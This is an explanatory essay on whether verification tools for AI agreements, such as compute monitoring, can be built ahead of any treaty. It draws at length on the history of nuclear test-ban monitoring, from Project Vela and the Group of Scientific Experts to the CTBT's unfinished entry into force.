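# Building Verification for AI Agreements Before the Agreements Exist

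## What does it mean to build verification before an agreement?

Verification is the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. It is most familiar from arms control, where satellites photograph missile silos, inspectors visit factories and seismometers detect underground explosions. Some people now want to build verification tools for AI before there is an agreement to verify. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes the statement's call for an international effort on both technical and governmental tools. No binding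 international agreement yet limits the training of advanced AI, so verification tools completed now would have no such agreement to check.

One precedent for building verification before an agreement takes effect is the worldwide network for detecting nuclear explosions, which has operated for more than two decades under a treaty that has never become legally binding.

### Why rivals refuse deals they cannot check

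Two rivals may both prefer that neither builds a certain weapon, yet both build it because each suspects the other of cheating. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do worse because neither can rely on the other. They call the party that has to show its compliance the prover, and the party that checks it the verifier. In many treaties each state is both. A state can do some checking from outside, without the prover's help, using its own satellites and seismometers, which diplomats call national technical means. Cooperative verification requires the prover to open a building or hand over records.

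Coxhead and Jepsen (2009) write in *Putting the CTBT into practice*, a brief for the London verification group VERTIC, that verification is meant partly to catch violations and partly to deter them. Because much of its effect comes from deterrence, detection only has to be likely enough that cheating isn't worth the risk.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that a state that wants a deal may still keep inspectors out because they would learn more than they came for. In their model, one state could arm in secret, and another could respond with war or an arms build-up of its own. Both would save money with a deal, but it holds only if monitoring meets two requirements. The transparency requirement is that monitoring makes the first state's conduct visible enough that secret arming is not worthwhile. The security requirement is that monitoring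 does not give the second state so much militarily useful information that it would rather exploit the information than keep its word. If the least openness that meets the first requirement is more than the most that the second allows, the states cannot reach a deal, however costly the arms race.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their starkest case. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so a serious inspection had to include them, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to bring about his overthrow. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and senior American officials took the obstruction as proof of guilt.

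An example with invented numbers shows how the two requirements interact. Suppose a prover gains 30 units by cheating undetected and loses 20 if the verifier catches it. If the chance of detection is *p*, the expected gain from cheating is 30(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 30 − 50*p*, which reaches zero at *p* = 0.6. The verifier therefore needs at least a 60% chance of catching a violation. Suppose also that inspectors learn secrets worth half a unit for every percentage point of detection they provide, and that the verifier would break the deal once it held secrets worth more than 20 units. The talks then fail, because the prover can safely allow only enough inspection for a 40% chance of detection.

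Suppose the inspectors had a device that leaked only a quarter of a unit of secrets per point of detection. Inspection could then safely reach 80%, and any arrangement between 60% and 80% would satisfy both sides. Alternatively, the inspectors could work without the device, alongside satellites that provide 30 points of detection by themselves. (Adding the points together is a simplification.) The satellites take their pictures with or without a deal, so including them in the deal reveals no additional secrets. The inspectors need to supply only the other 30 points, which leaks 15 units of secrets and stays under the limit of 20.

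On Coe and Vaynman's account, American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a freeze of strategic weapons in 1964 but succeeded in the similar SALT I talks a few years later, after satellites had made it possible to monitor such a deal from outside. Their second case is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which covered missiles on mobile launchers that satellites could easily miss. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided that it could not accept such inspections itself. A narrower scheme rescued the negotiation. It gave inspectors access to one production plant and used a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of the permitted ones.

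Neither case is a clear example of building verification first, though. Governments built spy satellites to spy, and the INF sensor came out of the negotiation. Politics also played a large part in the Soviet change of heart, since the leadership had concluded that its generals were resisting inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence. The cases therefore support the claim that better tools can make a deal possible, but they are weaker evidence that tools built ahead of time would bring one about.

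Better tools can also make matters worse. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the Coe and Vaynman argument to AI and notes that improved analysis extracts more from the same data, including things the prover never meant to reveal. A prover therefore has to worry about what a rival might infer years later from stored records. In the example above, if such analysis raised the leak from 0.25 to 0.4 units per point, safe inspection would fall from 80% to 50% and there would be no deal, even though the verifier's equipment had improved.

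### The test ban and AI

Provisional operation means running a verification system before the treaty that would give it legal force takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which prohibits all nuclear explosions, has such a system. The treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and that November its signatories set up a Preparatory Commission to build the system and promote ratification. The Commission publishes as CTBTO, the name of the permanent organisation that is to replace it once the treaty is in force. By July 2026 the treaty had 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026), but it is still not in force because all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 must ratify first and some have not. Its International Monitoring System (IMS) uses seismic stations, hydroacoustic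 stations for sound in the oceans, infrasound stations for very low sound in the air, and radionuclide stations that sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The plan is for 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, and 293 of the stations were certified by the end of 2025, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The Commission's data centre screens the signals and reports unusual events, and governments judge whether any was a nuclear test. The network has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, according to CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map*.

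For AI, the closest equivalent to a detectable explosion is the use of many chips at once. Developers train and run advanced models on thousands of specialised processors in data centres that draw large amounts of power. This processing power is called compute, and whatever a set of chips is doing at a given time is its workload. Harack and colleagues favour checking compute because chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to control than data or algorithms. Compute monitoring means checking claims about the workloads in a data centre, while chip tracking means recording who holds the chips and checking where they are. The terms of an agreement are still undecided. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the United States and China lead a group of states in capping the size of training runs. Daley examines a less restrictive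 agreement, in which the two countries would declare any training run above a set size and submit it to monitoring.

Either version still faces the trade-off between transparency and security. The same cluster of chips may serve a commercial product, permitted research and an intelligence agency. A monitor checking the size of a training run could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its compute or how a leading company organises its most valuable process. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, puts his hope in computing techniques that would let a verifier see only the result of a check. In 2025 he and his colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but that five years of serious effort would probably change that, using technology still to be built.

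### Two meanings of "before"

A verification system can be built before negotiation, when there is no text, or before entry into force, when states have signed a text that does not yet bind them. People who cite the test ban as a model for AI tend not to distinguish the two.

Research on detecting nuclear tests from a distance began many years before 1996, but construction of the CTBT's own monitoring system started only after states had signed the treaty, as Coxhead and Jepsen note. *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities* dates the first certified facilities to 2000 and the three-hundredth to 2019. The builders were therefore working from a finished text that specified where to put the stations. The treaty banned a single activity, one that usually produces large physical effects, and its signatories had agreed to create and fund a Commission.

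AI is at the earlier stage. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other authors, describes checking methods, some more mature than others, that need more research, testing and contact with governments and industry. Some proposals start with companies instead of states. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors confirm the figures. Auditors could start this work before any government had agreed to a limit.

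Anyone who builds verification before an agreement exists has to guess what a future treaty will require, and has no signatories to fund the work. However, a working verification system for AI might still influence which limits diplomats consider worth proposing. When the IMS stations were built, the treaty text was already fixed and the remaining question was who would ratify it. The IMS record is therefore direct evidence about what happens between signature and entry into force. Applying it to AI requires further argument, and the older seismic research may be the closer parallel.

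### Momentum, substitution and entrenchment

Those who want to build verification early mostly expect a momentum effect, in which having verification available makes a binding agreement more likely or brings it sooner. Harack and colleagues make this case without using the term. They argue that investing now lowers the cost of checking and eases the security worries that come with it, which widens the choice of deals. If they are right, then as the tools improve, governments should stop objecting that a deal can't be checked and go on to sign or ratify, and diplomats should borrow tested procedures for their drafts. If governments drop that objection only to raise another, the momentum effect is weak, and there is reason to expect some of this. In early 1963, the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive test ban, and the United States wanted seven.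 Daley observes that both figures were political judgements about how much doubt was tolerable. A better seismometer would have reduced the doubt without settling how much of it either government would accept.

The substitution effect works in the opposite direction. States get the information they want from early verification and so feel less need to bind themselves. The test ban makes this possible. CTBTO (2025) describes the station data as a way for the treaty's parties to verify compliance after entry into force, but the Commission already supplies data and analysis to every signatory, whether or not it has ratified. Under substitution, a state would use the data and help pay for the network year after year without ratifying, and its officials would cite the existing monitoring when explaining why the treaty can wait. States cannot get on-site inspections this way, because inspectors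 can visit the place of a suspected violation only once the treaty is in force. A government that badly wanted such inspections would still have a reason to ratify, so indifference to them would be a further sign of substitution.

An interim institution becomes entrenched when it acquires budgets, staff and users that sustain it indefinitely without a binding agreement. Signs of this include funding that holds steady whether or not ratifications arrive, users who care about the data but have no stake in the treaty, and long-range plans that do not depend on entry into force. Some of the material in CTBTO's report for 2025 would fit. More than 130 stations received maintenance or technical support that year, the Secretariat was working out how to replace ageing equipment, and a scientific conference drew over 2,000 people. But the network would need repairs even if the treaty were about to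 enter into force, so maintenance alone proves little. It would be stronger evidence if signatories stopped treating the provisional arrangement as something that ought to end.

The three effects can occur together. One network might persuade a hesitant government to ratify, give another all the information it wants, and employ several hundred people who keep it running in either case. Entrenchment can support momentum by preserving a system until politics improves, or support substitution by making governments more comfortable with waiting. So the CTBT's failure to enter into force does not show which effect has been at work. Better evidence is what particular governments did, when they did it and what reasons they gave.

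It is also possible that early verification makes little difference. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* starts from the premise that rivals must be open to a deal in principle before it is useful to ask how to enforce one. Vaynman's later work, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, ties arms control to domestic upheavals such as changes of leadership. If such politics decides whether agreements are made, ratifications should follow elections and rivalries, and the number of working monitoring stations should have no visible effect.

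## Did early seismic cooperation help produce the test-ban treaty?

When governments began negotiating a comprehensive test ban in January 1994, seismologists had been working out how to verify one for more than three decades. That work may have helped the negotiators finish in under three years, and most of the seismic design of the treaty's monitoring network came from it. The treaty's timing is harder to explain by this preparation, because governments kept testing for decades while detection improved.

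### Project Vela

On 19 September 1957 the United States set off a 1.7-kiloton device called Rainier under the Nevada desert. It was the first underground test to contain all its radioactive products, so only its seismic waves could reveal it at a distance. Nobody was sure how far those waves carried. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that the US Atomic Energy Commission first announced a maximum detection distance of 400 km. After scientists protested, the commission raised the figure to 3,700 km because of one recording in Alaska, although the same instrument had picked up numerous signals of similar size within 24 hours.

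Experts from both blocs met in Geneva in 1958 and outlined a global monitoring network that was never built. The following year a US panel called for much more basic research in seismology, and the US government set up Project Vela to fund it. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency ran the project. One branch built satellites to detect explosions in space and the atmosphere, and another developed ground instruments for high-altitude tests. The branch for underground tests, Vela Uniform, funded university seismology on an unprecedented scale.

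Its most widely used product was the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, about 120 stations with identical instruments in some 60 countries. The Soviet Union and China did not take part. Researchers of any nationality could buy copies of the recordings for any purpose, and geologists soon used them to map the earthquake belts that outline the Earth's plates. Many of the network's users therefore had no stake in a test ban. When a National Academies panel later asked foreign seismologists about the network, those who replied overwhelmingly favoured keeping and improving it.

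Some of Vela's results counted against a ban. In 1964 its scientists exploded a 5.3-kiloton device in a Mississippi salt dome, and two years later they exploded a much smaller one in the resulting cavity. The cavity muffled the signal by a factor of about 70, so opponents of a ban could now cite a demonstrated way to hide a small test.

Researchers also learned to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, while an earthquake comes from rock slipping along a fault. If the two send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the earthquake usually produces much stronger waves along the surface. Comparing the two kinds of wave separates most earthquakes from explosions, if the event is large enough for both to be measured. By 1969, seismologists from ten countries, including four nuclear powers, had published a joint assessment through the Stockholm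 peace research institute SIPRI. In Console's summary, they judged tests of 10 kilotons or more easy to detect anywhere and tests of 1 to 10 kilotons detectable in most regions. They expected difficulty with tests below 1 kiloton, especially if the tester used a cavity.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

Vela was an American programme, and a treaty needed data that the Soviet Union would also trust. The effort to provide such data began in Sweden. After a meeting of experts in Geneva in July 1973, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, two researchers at the Swedish defence research establishment, concluded that occasional meetings would achieve nothing and wanted a standing group with a political mandate. Sweden proposed one in March 1976, and on 22 July the UN-linked disarmament forum in Geneva, later renamed the Conference on Disarmament, created the Group of Scientific Experts.

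According to Console's attendance list, Romania was the only Warsaw Pact state at the opening session that August. The Soviet Union and its other allies joined within the next three sessions. The Group worked by consensus, so every report and data format needed unanimous agreement. Its remit was also narrow. Stations would record signals, national centres would pass them on, and international centres would locate the events. Romney, Huszar and colleagues (1986) add in *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment* that each country would then decide for itself whether a nuclear test had taken place. That rule, which survives in the treaty, let rivals cooperate without having to agree on whether a test had occurred.

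The experts divided the data into two levels. Level I consisted of measurements that an analyst read off a recording, such as the arrival time and size of a wave. Level II was the recorded waveform, which contains far more data and lets someone else check the analyst's reading.

The Group's first full technical test, from 15 October to 14 December 1984, exchanged only Level I data. Seventy-five stations in 37 countries contributed, and most sent their readings over the telex circuits that weather services use. Centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington compiled lists of events. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986), only 74% of the data messages reached the centres at first, and 83% after requests to resend. The rate was 96% for Europe and 40% for Peru. Most of the losses probably came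 from poor organisation, such as wrong message headings and late notice to the weather service. The organisers had allowed two weeks to set up communications, but a single routing change could take four to six. Analysts also struggled with the volume of local events, including 1,044 eruptions of Mount Erebus that one Antarctic station logged.

A design on paper would not have revealed mundane failures like these. The experts recommended modern digital stations, at least six weeks of preparation, and weekly reports on message traffic.

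According to a progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1986), when the Group planned its next steps in March 1986, some delegations argued that its work was "organically linked" with progress on a treaty. Others replied that such matters were outside a technical group's responsibilities. Delegations that wanted a treaty had some reason to insist on the link, since a government could otherwise cite the experiments as its contribution to a test ban while refusing to negotiate one. That August, the Soviet Union proposed exchanging waveforms.

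The second test collected 42 days of data, including waveforms, in April, May and June 1991. Sixty stations in 34 countries sent data by satellite and computer links as well as the old telex system. The preliminary report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991) was frank about the results. Fewer than 2% of messages had format errors, but a fifth of the 65,000 reported signals arrived after the deadline, and more than half of all the signals could not be matched to any event. Four centres, now including Canberra, analysed the data in parallel, and all four reported only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins. Half the stations were in or near Europe, so the network detected European quarry blasts but covered Africa and South America poorly. After fifteen years, the Group had also not yet addressed how to identify the source of an event, which is what governments most want to know.

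The disagreement among centres led the experts to choose a single international data centre. They had decided on it by August 1992, according to their report to the Conference on Disarmament (1992). They also wanted more automatic analysis and an evenly spread network built around arrays, which are clusters of seismometers whose combined recordings reveal weak signals.

The third test put this design into practice. A prototype data centre in Arlington, Virginia, began receiving data from northern Europe in 1993, and full operation started on 1 January 1995. Stations now sent continuous recordings, not just selected segments, and analysts issued a daily bulletin. The Group had planned for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations. By January 1996, 45 countries were supplying data from 42 primary and 85 auxiliary stations, according to *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), a paper from the Norwegian seismic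 institute NORSAR. Recruitment had been harder and much slower than expected, and had often depended on one country paying or training another.

The prototype's bulletin also missed 207 events that NORSAR (1995) found in its own bulletin for the first eight months of 1995. North and Stead's *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center* reports that analysts had to throw out roughly half of the events the software proposed because they were false, and had to add about a tenth of the events in the final bulletin themselves.

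Even so, the experiment was recognisably the treaty's system. By early 1996, most of the primary stations proposed for the IMS were already taking part in it. The Arlington centre added hydroacoustic and radionuclide data that year. At its last session, in August 1996, the Group sent the Conference on Disarmament recommendations for an orderly move from the experiment to the IMS. The software later moved to Vienna, and many of the Group's members later worked for the Preparatory Commission or sat on its technical working group.

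### American and Soviet scientists at the test sites

Private citizens arranged more direct cooperation outside the Group. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences that each would help set up seismic stations near the other country's main test site. That summer seismologists from the University of California, San Diego began recording in Kazakhstan, at the first of three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site. Stations near the Nevada test site followed.

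The Soviet Union had suspended testing in August 1985, so at first the Kazakh stations had no nuclear explosions to record. When testing resumed in February 1987, Soviet officials made the Americans switch their instruments off during tests. The scientists still learned that the ground there was quiet and carried high-frequency waves well, so stations inside the country could detect smaller explosions than distant stations could. The stations also weakened the old assumption that Moscow would never admit foreign instruments. But Mikhail Gorbachev was already campaigning for a test ban when he allowed the stations, so they were partly a result of the political change they are sometimes said to have caused.

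The two governments, meanwhile, were arguing about the size of explosions. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, and the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to individual explosions used for purposes such as digging canals. The United States had ratified neither treaty. The Reagan administration said it could not verify compliance with the limit and accused the Soviet Union of likely violations.

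Much of the quarrel arose from differences in geology. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield *Y*, in kilotons, from its magnitude *m* with the formula *m* = *a* + *b* log *Y*, where *a* depends on the rock. Waves leaving the old, hard rock of Semipalatinsk lose less energy than waves leaving Nevada, so *a* is higher there. Suppose *a* is 0.3 higher and *b* is 0.75 at both sites. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test would overstate its yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, and would mistake a legal 150-kiloton test for one of about 377 kilotons.

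The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 let the United States and the Soviet Union each measure a nuclear explosion on the other's territory. Soviet scientists went to Nevada for a test on 17 August, and Americans went to Semipalatinsk for one on 14 September. Both explosions had planned yields between 100 and 150 kilotons. The American government favoured a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower an electrical cable into the ground close to the device. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield. The Soviet side preferred seismic measurement, which needs no access to the weapon. The teams used both methods, so they could check seismic estimates made from a distance against measurements made metres from the explosion.

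New verification protocols followed on 1 June 1990. For larger tests, they allowed both the cable method and recording at agreed seismic stations in the testing country. The US Senate approved the two treaties 98 to 0 that September, and they entered into force on 11 December, 16 and 14 years after they were signed.

This is good evidence for a momentum effect. A government had named verification as its reason for not ratifying, the two sides tested a remedy together, and ratification followed two years later. However, the experiment was part of formal talks that had opened in November 1987, so the two sides did not develop it ahead of a negotiation. Both governments also said that they were already keeping to the 150-kiloton limit, so ratification required little change from them. And the cable method does not solve the problem of monitoring a complete ban, because it measures an announced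 explosion at a known spot, whereas monitors of a complete ban have to find out whether anyone has set off an explosion at all.

### Why 1994?

Governments passed up several earlier chances to agree on a comprehensive test ban, which suggests they were not waiting for better detection. The SIPRI assessment was available in 1969. From 1977 to 1980 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated directly on a comprehensive ban and got as far as discussing seismic stations on one another's territory, but the talks lapsed as relations worsened. The Group delivered its first report during those talks, in March 1978. In 1984 the Conference on Disarmament met for 24 weeks without agreeing to set up a committee on a test ban, and that October its scientists began a two-month rehearsal for monitoring such a ban.

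The politics of testing then changed much faster than the seismology. Kazakhstan closed the Semipalatinsk site in August 1991 after a mass protest movement, and Gorbachev announced a moratorium in October. France suspended its tests in April 1992. That autumn the US Congress imposed a nine-month pause and set a date in 1996 after which American testing would end unless another state tested. President Clinton extended the pause the next year. Britain, which tested in Nevada, had to stop too. By 1994 China was the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers still testing, with two explosions that year according to SIPRI. Taking part in the technical work evidently committed a government to very little. Chinese scientists had been attending the Group since at least 1986, and France resumed testing in 1995 even though French scientists had contributed data to the 1984 test.

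Seismology may have had some influence on the moratoria. By 1992, American legislators who wanted a pause in testing could better answer the charge that Moscow would cheat undetected. But the Soviet Union had collapsed by then, which also weakened the argument for matching its weapons.

Politics also influenced the technical work. North and Stead, who worked at the prototype data centre, write that rapid political changes after the 1991 test removed long-standing objections to sending continuous data. The prototype centre then received substantial extra funding. The third test, which most resembles the treaty's network, therefore owed a good deal to the same political changes that made the treaty possible. Its full-scale operation began a year after treaty negotiations started, so the test was partly a result of the move toward a treaty, not only preparation for it.

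There is a stronger case that the Group influenced the treaty's text. Under the negotiating mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, diplomats had to take the Group's work into account. On 25 March 1994, two months into the talks, they received the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts* (1994), which covered seismic monitoring and plans for the third test. The Group's design had about 50 primary and 100 to 150 auxiliary stations feeding one data centre, and the treaty has 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations and one data centre.

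The treaty also provides for radionuclide, hydroacoustic and infrasound monitoring, none of which had an equivalent of the Group to develop it. NORSAR's paper describes seismic monitoring as the most developed of the four methods, largely because of the Group's work. Yet the negotiators agreed on all four in the same text, so two decades of joint testing can't have been necessary for agreeing on a monitoring method. The comparison is imperfect because the other networks borrowed the seismic network's structure, in which stations send data to a central data centre, and so benefited from some of the Group's preparation.

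The preparation most plausibly helped by saving time, and the negotiators had little to spare. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, dates the negotiation from 1994 to 1996. In those years the diplomats also had to settle what counted as a nuclear explosion, who could demand an inspection and how the treaty would enter into force. SIPRI reported that Russia and a group of non-aligned states wanted a text during 1995, before the American election campaign peaked and before Russia's own presidential election could complicate matters. If the delegations had also needed to invent a seismic network, test it and persuade one another that it worked, they might well not have finished in 1996. So the Group probably helped governments finish a treaty that political change had led them to start. Its help may still have been decisive, because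 a two-year delay would have extended the talks into May 1998, when India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons.

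## Why is the test-ban treaty still not in force?

The test-ban treaty, finished in 1996, has an unusually demanding entry rule. Under Article XIV, all 44 listed states must ratify the treaty before it binds anybody, and nine have not. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 needed ratifications from any 65 states. Under that rule, the test ban would have entered into force in about 2001. The delay is therefore due more to the entry rule, and the few governments that can use it as a veto, than to any general reluctance to ban testing.

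### Article XIV and the list of 44

The treaty takes effect 180 days after the last of the 44 states ratifies it. Because it had not taken effect within three years of opening for signature, the states that have ratified can hold conferences and decide by consensus how to speed up ratification. States that have only signed may attend as observers. Fourteen of these conferences have been held. The one in 2023 drew more than 86 states, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). It called on the remaining states to sign and ratify, and it chose Norway and Panama to coordinate the lobbying. A conference can do little more than that, since it cannot remove a state from the list or declare that 43 ratifications are enough.

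The 44 are the states that took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament and had a nuclear power reactor or research reactor, according to lists kept by the International Atomic Energy Agency. A research reactor was enough, so the 44 include Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as well as the United States. The criteria don't mention nuclear weapons, but all nine nuclear-armed states meet them, including Israel, which has never confirmed that it has such weapons.

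Russia, China and Britain in particular wanted a rule that would keep the test ban from taking effect without India, Pakistan and Israel. Those three had stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement that recognises only five nuclear powers. Without such a rule, the five would give up testing for good while the other three remained free to test. But the rule also gave a veto to each of the 44 states whose ratification it required.

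India was the first country to propose a test ban, in 1954, but it became this treaty's main opponent. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) recounts that in January 1996 the Indian ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, proposed text that tied the ban to eliminating nuclear weapons within an agreed time. India also wanted to outlaw any release of nuclear energy, however small, from compressing nuclear material. France, Britain and the United States would accept wording that described curbs on weapons development as a consequence of the treaty, but not as an aim. To India, the treaty seemed to let countries with long test records keep improving their weapons by other means.

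In June 1996 India announced that it would not sign, but the final text kept it on the list of states that must ratify before the treaty takes effect. The Indian government objected that other countries had made its signature a condition of their own treaty, and it saw the planned conferences as a way to pressure it. The list imposes no legal duty on India, because a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent, but the treaty cannot take effect until India ratifies. India's complaint therefore had some substance, since a government that holds up a popular treaty can expect pressure. India blocked consensus in Geneva that August, and the treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions (Aust, Asada and colleagues, 2008, *A New Look at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*). Only Bhutan and Libya voted with India.

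### The nine missing states

Tonga became the 179th of the treaty's 188 signatories to ratify in July 2026, CTBTO reported, but it is not one of the 44 listed states that must ratify before the treaty can enter into force. Nine of those states had still not ratified at the end of August, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

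Nine of the 44 ratifications required for the treaty to enter into force are missing, the same number as in 2008. Total ratifications have risen by 35 since then, but among those 44 states, only Indonesia has newly ratified, in 2012, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

| State | Signed | Position it has taken in public |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1996 | Supports the treaty, but its legislature has not completed ratification |
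| Egypt | 1996 | Israel should first join the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| India | No | The treaty does not commit the nuclear powers to disarm by a set date |
| Iran | 1996 | The nuclear powers have failed to disarm; also objects to sharing a regional group with Israel |
| Israel | 1996 | Wants a complete verification system, protection against abusive inspections, equal standing in the treaty's governing bodies, and ratification by its neighbours |
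| North Korea | No | Gives no reason specific to the treaty; defends its tests as a deterrent |
| Pakistan | No | Will not join before India |
| Russia | 1996 | Withdrew its ratification to match the United States |
| United States | 1996 | The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and the current administration opposes it |

Many of these governments are waiting for another country. Pakistan is waiting for India, and Egypt for Israel. Aust and colleagues thought it clear that at least some of the holdouts were waiting for the United States, and China is the usual example. India's tone has changed more than its position. In 1998 it promised the United Nations not to obstruct the treaty, but ten years later its prime minister ruled out signing. Of the countries in the table, only Israel gives the state of the verification system as a reason for holding back, and it has other reasons too.

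Russia's revocation of its ratification is the clearest evidence that a government can turn away from the treaty for reasons unrelated to monitoring. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000. In October 2023, with relations at their worst in decades over the war in Ukraine, President Putin suggested revoking the ratification to mirror the position of the United States, which had signed but never ratified. Parliament agreed within weeks, and he signed the law on 2 November. Russian officials said Russia would keep its monitoring stations running and would not test unless the United States did. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, called the move "a significant step in the wrong direction", as quoted in Arab News' *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

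Russia could take this step easily because the treaty was not yet binding. It is still a signatory, and under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a signatory must not defeat a treaty's purpose. Exploding a nuclear weapon would be hard to reconcile with that duty. But no inspectors check compliance, and a government can end the duty by announcing that it does not intend to join the treaty.

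### The Preparatory Commission's mandate

The signatories created the Preparatory Commission on 19 November 1996 through CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996). The Commission gets its authority from this resolution, which took effect at once, rather than from the treaty. The resolution also gives it the standing of an international organisation, so it can sign agreements with the countries that host its stations. Every signatory is a member, whether or not it has ratified the treaty, so the United States, China, Russia, Egypt, Iran and Israel all help to run the Commission. India, Pakistan and North Korea have no seat because they have not signed.

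Article IV of the treaty requires the verification system to be ready to work when the treaty enters into force. That happens 180 days after the last required ratification, and a remote station takes years to build, so the Commission has to build in advance. Its mandate covers operating the stations and the data centre provisionally "as necessary", writing the manuals, training inspectors and buying their equipment. It must also report to the first conference of the treaty's parties on whether the system is ready. The Commission dissolves when that conference ends, and its assets pass to the permanent organisation.

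The resolution has no deadline and no plan in case the conference never meets. A temporary body can therefore continue for decades without any government having to propose making it permanent, which is one reason to take the possibility of entrenchment seriously.

Members are supposed to decide by consensus. If they can't, the chair waits 24 hours and tries again. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can settle matters of substance. One working group handles money and administration, and another handles verification. A secretariat, which had 325 fixed-term staff at the end of 2025, does the daily work.

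Members pay according to the UN's scale of contributions, adjusted for the difference in membership, so a large country that has not ratified pays far more than a small one that has. A member that is a year late in paying normally loses its vote. Between 1997 and 2025 the Commission's budgets came to about $3.1 billion, and roughly 80% of that went to verification. The 2026 budget is about $139 million, the same as in 2025, with no allowance for inflation. Payment has become less reliable. By the end of 2025 the Commission had collected about 84% of the money due for that year, compared with 93 to 95% a year earlier, and only 104 states had paid in full.

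### What works before entry into force

The provisional system already does most of what the treaty requires of the monitoring network. Signatories receive about 14 terabytes of data and analysis a year. In 2024, the certified infrasound stations delivered 97.5% of their expected data, and the primary seismic stations delivered 87.8%.

Some governments have deliberately kept the system from operating fully. In 2008, Aust and colleagues reported that the data centre was not working around the clock, partly for lack of money and partly because some members did not want it to. China was among the states that objected to others getting all the benefits of the network without committing themselves to the treaty. Those governments evidently saw the risk of a substitution effect and tried to withhold some of the benefits.

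None of the treaty's procedures for resolving a suspected violation can be used until it enters into force. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) describes how the procedures would work. A party could demand an explanation from another party, which would have 48 hours to answer. It could also go through the Executive Council, a body of 51 states that the treaty would create, and get a reply within 96 hours. Or it could request an on-site inspection, which would need the votes of at least 30 council members. For now, there is no council to receive such a request, and no state has a duty to admit inspectors. The Commission can only practice inspections, and it planned a large field exercise in Namibia for 2026, the first of its kind since 2014.

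Even if the treaty entered into force, governments would have to judge the evidence themselves. By contrast, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency report violations of nuclear safeguards agreements to the agency's board.

### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

A dispute in early 2026 showed what the missing procedures are for. On 6 February, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out secret nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said that China had hidden them by decoupling, which means muffling an explosion in a cavity. He also accused China of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, but he gave no yield for the 2020 event. His speech is reproduced in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026).

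In a statement from CTBTO (2026), the Commission's head, Robert Floyd, replied the same day that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. A Chinese ambassador cited this reply when he rejected the accusation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

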